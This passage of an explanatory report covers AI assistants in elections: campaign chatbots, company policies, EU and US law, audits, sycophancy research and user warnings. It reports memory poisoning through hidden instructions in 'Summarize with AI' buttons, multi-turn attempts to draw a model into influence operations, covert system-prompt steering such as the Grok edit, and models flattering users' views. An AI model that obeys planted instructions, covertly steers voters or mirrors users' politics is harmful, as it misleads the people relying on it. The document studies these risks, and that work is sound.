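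AI companies report some influence operations themselves. OpenAI has published regular reports on the misuse of its models since February 2024. According to InternetUA, it has banned accounts tied to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin network that used ChatGPT to write material for Russian campaigns. In its early reports, OpenAI said it had found no sign that the operations had gained a significantly larger audience by using its models. This measures reach rather than persuasion, but a post that hardly anyone reads can't change many votes. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that hostile groups mostly use AI for routine work such as translation, which makes their existing operations cheaper.

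### Chatbots that campaign in the 2026 midterms

Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reported that vendors offered some American candidates bots that imitate the candidate in text messages, hold personalised conversations with thousands of voters at once, and record what each voter wants.

Records of voters' conversations with a chatbot may be more useful to a campaign than the chatbot's personalised replies, because the campaign could use them to identify undecided voters and their concerns, and then decide where to send its volunteers. But Chen and colleagues found it hard to get people to talk to a political chatbot.

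Not every campaign company wants to use AI bots to text voters. Nathan Rifkin, who helps run the progressive firm Scale to Win, said the risks outweigh the benefits because a bot can give out false information, or people can get it to say "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice, according to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company bans the use of its products for mass campaign messages and doesn't accept political advertisements on ChatGPT.

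Campaigns also used AI to make advertisements. An AI-generated video shown to everyone costs less to produce than a filmed one, but it can't answer a voter's objections and raises much the same questions as any other advertisement.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

A month after the midterms, no published review of elections in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether steered assistants or AI-tailored messages changed any votes. Anthropic's review of the midterms covers what people asked Claude, not how the answers affected them. Most other research tested accuracy. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), for example, assessed six models before the vote. Demos found misinformation in about a third of the tests it ran before the 2026 Scottish election, according to Anchor Change. Greene and Shapiro, working with the University of Pennsylvania, found that every major commercial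 model answered questions about voting in the American midterms much worse in Spanish than in English. That gap could affect who manages to vote, even if nobody intended it.

Without such reviews, most of what is known comes from leaks, audits, company reports and mistakes. These sources miss subtle attempts. Suppose outsiders discover nine of ten crude attempts to steer an assistant but only one of ten subtle ones. Nine in ten known cases will then be crude, although half of all attempts were subtle. Grok's remarks about South Africa therefore don't show that companies are bad at steering. Subtle steering may also achieve less, since the covert assistant tested by Velez and colleagues barely changed anyone's views.

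Claims about how well these methods work tend to be exaggerated. A firm that sells advice on chatbots has a reason to blame a candidate's defeat on chatbots, and GoLaxy had a reason to impress its customers. According to *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Organisations that monitor disinformation also get more attention for reporting a rate of 33% than one of 5%, which is a good reason to ask for their full list of questions.

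AI companies' reports have a different gap, because a company can detect misuse only on its own service. GoLaxy used a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A group that runs such a model on its own computers has no account for OpenAI to ban, and no AI company sees its conversations.

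## Rules, design choices and tests of whether they help

Steering users towards a political view and mirroring the views they already hold need different remedies. Banning political advertising doesn't stop an assistant from agreeing with whoever is using it. If a model is trained to flatter less, its owner can still add political instructions to the system prompt. Laws and company policies mostly deal with steering, while researchers have mostly tested ways to reduce flattery or make users more sceptical.

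### What the companies forbid

In 2026, OpenAI allowed campaigns to use ChatGPT for planning, translation and everyday writing, but not to mass-produce text, images or video for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The company has promised to keep political advertisements out of ChatGPT only for "this cycle", so it could allow them before the next election.

Anthropic's rules, as the company summarises them, focus more on deception than OpenAI's rule does. They forbid deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence political debate, and misleading information about voting, but Anthropic treats an honest request for campaign material as legitimate. If AI appeals to campaigns mainly because it lets them produce a lot of material cheaply, OpenAI's rule restricts them more.

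To test compliance, Anthropic gave its models 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all of them properly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8% properly. The rates fell to 94% and 90% in longer simulated conversations where someone tried step by step to get help with an influence operation. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic also monitors real use, which could stop a person who keeps trying.

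Both companies' usage policies restrict their customers. A usage policy would not have prevented the edit that made Grok talk about South Africa, because the edit came from inside xAI. OpenAI also has a published rule that ChatGPT should not conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users in a particular direction. That rule covers steering by the company, but outsiders need a way to check whether the model follows it.

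### Checking answers from outside

Velez and colleagues conclude from their field experiment that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. This is less reassuring about slanted answers to voters' direct questions, because the slant is hidden even though voters know what subject they are asking about.

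An auditor can look for such a slant by asking the same question many times every week and watching for a change in the answers. Suppose half of an assistant's answers normally favour a ballot measure. To reliably detect a rise to 60%, an auditor would need about 400 answers from before the change and 400 from after it, by the rule of thumb used earlier for experiments on people. Detecting a rise to 52% would take about 10,000 from each period. Software can collect that many, and Greene and Shapiro gathered nearly 90,000 for their audit of propaganda.

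An auditor can't infer steering from a change in an assistant's answers alone, because a routine update can also shift them. Some steering would not show up in the average answer. The assistant in the field experiment argued against each user's opinion, so its arguments for and against a basic income would have roughly cancelled out across users. To detect this, an auditor would have to set up accounts that express different opinions and compare the answers they receive.

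Anthropic is working with three outside organisations, including a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a review of how Claude handles subjects such as politics. Invited reviewers may get better access than uninvited ones, but a company can prepare for a review it knows about, so uninvited audits are still useful.

### What European law covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) governs political advertising. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Paid political advertisements must carry a label that names the sponsor and discloses any targeting. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if they collected the data from those people and got their explicit consent for this purpose. Even with consent, they may not profile people using sensitive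 data such as political opinions.

An assistant's ordinary answer to a question about tax is not political advertising, because nobody has paid for it and it isn't designed to influence a vote. If a party paid for the assistant to praise its candidate, the regulation would apply.

A company that steers its own assistant for its own reasons is a harder case. The definition of political advertising includes messages that an organisation produces in-house to influence a vote, but only the chapter on targeting applies to in-house work. It seems odd that a company would need people's consent to use its assistant's memories of them to decide whom to steer, but would not even need a label if it steered everybody the same way.

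The EU's AI Act, a separate and broader law, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and is likely to cause significant harm. Secret instructions to argue for a policy could count as deceptive, but a regulator would struggle to prove significant harm from an effect as small as the field experiment's 1 point. The ban would be even harder to apply to an assistant that merely agrees too much.

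The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence votes as "high-risk", so companies must assess and manage their risks before selling them in the EU. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives as examples a chatbot that a party uses to win over voters and a tool that recommends parties based on a voter's views. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk are a neutral chatbot that tells people where to vote and a program that drafts slogans for a party to review and use.

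The Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems that could influence votes only incidentally. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European pro-democracy group EPD, suggests that a general-purpose chatbot without safeguards against giving voting advice might still count as a voter advice tool, but calls this point unclear. It could matter a great deal, since four of the five chatbots that NPR tested in the United States named candidates when pushed. Even the final guidelines won't settle the question because they will not be binding, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out.

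Intention is also hard to prove. If a company secretly instructed its assistant to favour a candidate, the assistant would be a system intended to influence votes, but a regulator would first have to find the instruction.

The dates below come mainly from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. In July 2026 the EU adopted a delay to the high-risk rules, and the dates include it.

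| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover an ordinary answer about politics? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation (AI Act) | 2 February 2025 | Only if the answer is manipulative and likely to cause significant harm |
| Political advertising regulation | 10 October 2025 | No, unless it is paid for or designed to influence a vote |
| Duty to disclose that users are talking to an AI (AI Act) | 2 August 2026 | Yes, but it doesn't affect what the answer contains |
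| High-risk rules for systems meant to influence votes (AI Act) | 2 December 2027 | Probably not, but unclear if the assistant gives voting advice |

The duty to disclose is the only one of these rules that clearly covers everyday use, and it will probably change little because people who open ChatGPT know that they are talking to an AI. Labels may not help much elsewhere either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites a study titled "Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects."

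### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of either European law. In July 2025, President Trump issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. That December, Reuters reported that companies selling AI to the government would have to measure the AI's political bias (both noted in DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*). These rules apply to AI the government buys, but a company might find it easier to train one model for everyone than to keep a separate one for officials.

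OpenAI supports two bills in Congress. One would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, and the other would produce voluntary guidelines for election offices. Many states have laws against deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of candidates. Since 2019, California has also banned bots that hide their artificial identity to influence a vote. None of these measures would stop an assistant that discloses it is an AI from giving slanted but truthful answers. A law that required balance would probably be challenged on free-speech grounds.

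### Training models to flatter less

Developers can train some sycophancy out of a model. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that extra training on artificial examples made models less likely to repeat a user's opinion on questions with no correct answer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a document that describes this episode and a later training reward meant to reduce sycophancy.

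A model should still change its answer when a user gives it good evidence. Suppose the roofer tells the assistant, "You're wrong, this tax will ruin firms like mine." That is pressure without new evidence, so the answer should stay the same. If the roofer instead pastes in the text of the bill, which shows that the tax applies to the firm's profits, the assistant should change its answer. Training that rewards a model only for keeping its answer could make it ignore the bill as well as the complaint. The title of a 2026 paper, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, describes this risk.

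Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to train for both qualities. They split the training reward into five parts, including one each for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the information provided, and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. It also fell by up to 17 points on a separate test in which the user hints at an answer, although the training had not included such hints.

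Political questions are harder to train on because many have no correct answer to reward. Anderson Soares, a researcher on the Brazilian study of 21 models, told La Banca that tying answers to factual data could reduce mirroring, but that this is delicate on subjects where people disagree. Training could instead penalise a model for giving different conclusions to users with different politics. That would reduce mirroring without anyone having to decide which conclusion is right, though a model could avoid the penalty by giving everyone the same slant.

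### Asking differently

Users can also ask for a neutral analysis with arguments for and against, as Zanoni Dias, another of the Brazilian researchers, recommends. This is sensible, since opposing arguments seem to have helped bring people's choices together in the 30-decision experiment. But an assistant asked for both sides can still give the roofer three strong arguments against the tax and three weak ones for it.

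Better evidence supports phrasing an opinion as a question. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) took 40 debatable questions and turned each into ten statements of opinion, from plain claims to firm convictions. All 440 prompts went to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AI graders scored the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15. Answers to questions scored close to zero. Answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and they were more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded.

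Some of this gap is almost automatic, because a question contains no opinion for the model to praise. In a more useful test, Dubois and colleagues had the models themselves rewrite each statement as a question before answering, and compared this with telling them not to be sycophantic. Both methods reduced sycophancy. When one model did the rewriting and a second model saw only the question, sycophancy fell about 2.7 times as far as with the plain instruction, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model.

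A developer could add such a step without retraining the model. But the prompts covered hobbies, relationships and health, so the effect on politics is unknown. Rewriting also can't hide what the assistant already remembers. If its memory contains a year of the roofer's complaints about tax, asking "Would a higher top rate hurt the economy?" reveals the roofer's view about as clearly as a statement would.

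### Control over memory

Deleting those memories should help, if deletion works. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that assistants sometimes brought back memories they had been asked to delete, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Assistants may also hold memories planted by someone other than the user, and a political campaign could try to plant them. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages so that assistants would remember the companies as trusted sources or recommend their products first.

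Nobody seems to have measured how much political mirroring falls when users edit their memories or turn memory off. The benefit may be small for most people, because ChatGPT's memory tilted its answers only slightly in the Algorithms+Elections Project's test. A setting like Claude's, which leaves politics out of memory unless the user chooses otherwise, at least doesn't require people to find and delete the right entries.

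### Warning people about persuasion

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tried to prepare users rather than change the assistant. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a short warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds. The warning said that language models are not always accurate or balanced, can have motives beyond informing people, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate".

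In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some of them also learned which way the chatbot would argue. The chatbots nearly always argued against the participant's initial view. Averaged across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference beyond the general warning.

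The estimated reduction of about half depends on how the results are averaged. Without a warning, views moved by 8.4 points on average. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the warnings' effects in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, only a quarter of 8.4. The two methods probably weight the two experiments differently, so the true reduction could be well below half even though the confidence interval looks narrow. Either reduction is large for a few sentences of text.

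The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general. But people read it immediately before the conversation, and the experiments didn't test whether it would still work a week later or after someone had seen it many times. People might soon stop noticing a permanent notice at the bottom of the screen.

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a more partisan warning, and their experiment shows that scepticism can have a downside. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants first read one of three messages or nothing. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to talk them out of the belief in three exchanges.

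| Message before the chat | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| AI systems may be biased, in no particular direction | About the same | Not significant |
| ChatGPT's training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus evidence that Sam Altman supports the other party | 0.86 | 28% |

The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% with no message to 22% with the strongest one. People who read the strongest message also wrote more and argued back more. The researchers used only facts and real photographs. Democrats saw a picture of Altman with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw one of him with Nancy Pelosi. Both parties can therefore find material to convince their supporters that the same chatbot is against them.

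A general warning worked in one study but had no effect in the other, and the difference in wording may explain why. DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts, which suggests an honest mistake. Orchinik and Rand told participants that somebody might be using the AI to manipulate them. The topics also differed, and political attitudes may respond to warnings differently from beliefs about how the economy works.

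Scepticism makes people harder to persuade, whether a chatbot is manipulative or accurate. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that a better warning would make people more discerning, not just harder to persuade. Researchers could test whether a warning does this by giving it to people who talk to an accurate chatbot and people who talk to a misleading one. A good warning would reduce the misleading chatbot's influence much more than the accurate one's.

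### Whether everyone should get the same assistant

These remedies mostly assume that an assistant should not take its user's side, but not everybody agrees. People choose newspapers, churches and friends that share their values, and a devout Catholic who asks about assisted dying may want an answer that starts from Catholic teaching. In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Kirk and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which users can adapt a model to their own values within limits set by law and the company.

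OpenAI's policy tries to combine the two positions. The company promises that ChatGPT will be objective by default "with the user in control", and Altman has said that users should be able to make it "super woke" or conservative. Users who ask for a conservative assistant know about the slant, unlike the roofer, whose assistant inferred a political leaning from payroll questions. Much of the case for letting users choose therefore doesn't apply when an assistant mirrors their politics without being asked.

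Anyone who wants one neutral assistant for everyone must define neutrality, which is difficult even on a subject like rent control. The assistant could give both sides equal space, but that would make a view most economists reject look better supported than it is. It could report what most economists think, which many tenants would consider biased. Or it could decline to answer, but refusing can also favour one side. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English.

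A few companies make these choices for very many people. If they all adopt the same idea of the political centre, views outside it may start to look unreasonable, even if no one meant to influence anyone. A high score for even-handedness doesn't remove this worry, because the company that builds the model usually also writes the test. Letting the government define neutrality instead would give that power to politicians, who have an interest in how assistants describe them.

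Ghosh and colleagues propose replacing the single authoritative voice with several personas shown side by side, each with its own perspective, so that users have to compare them. The social worker asking about the top rate of tax might see answers from a free-market economist, a trade unionist and a small-business owner. Someone still has to choose which personas appear. The proposal also needs testing on real users, because they might read only the persona they already agree with. The design would then produce the same echo chamber as a flattering assistant.

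Another compromise would be to let users choose an assistant's values but not its facts. This fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that one-sided facts, more than praise, made people's views more extreme. But a short answer has room for only a few facts, and which ones matter depends partly on the reader's values. The roofer, for example, has good reason to want facts about small firms. A tester could allow for that and still check whether the answer includes the strongest evidence against the roofer's view.
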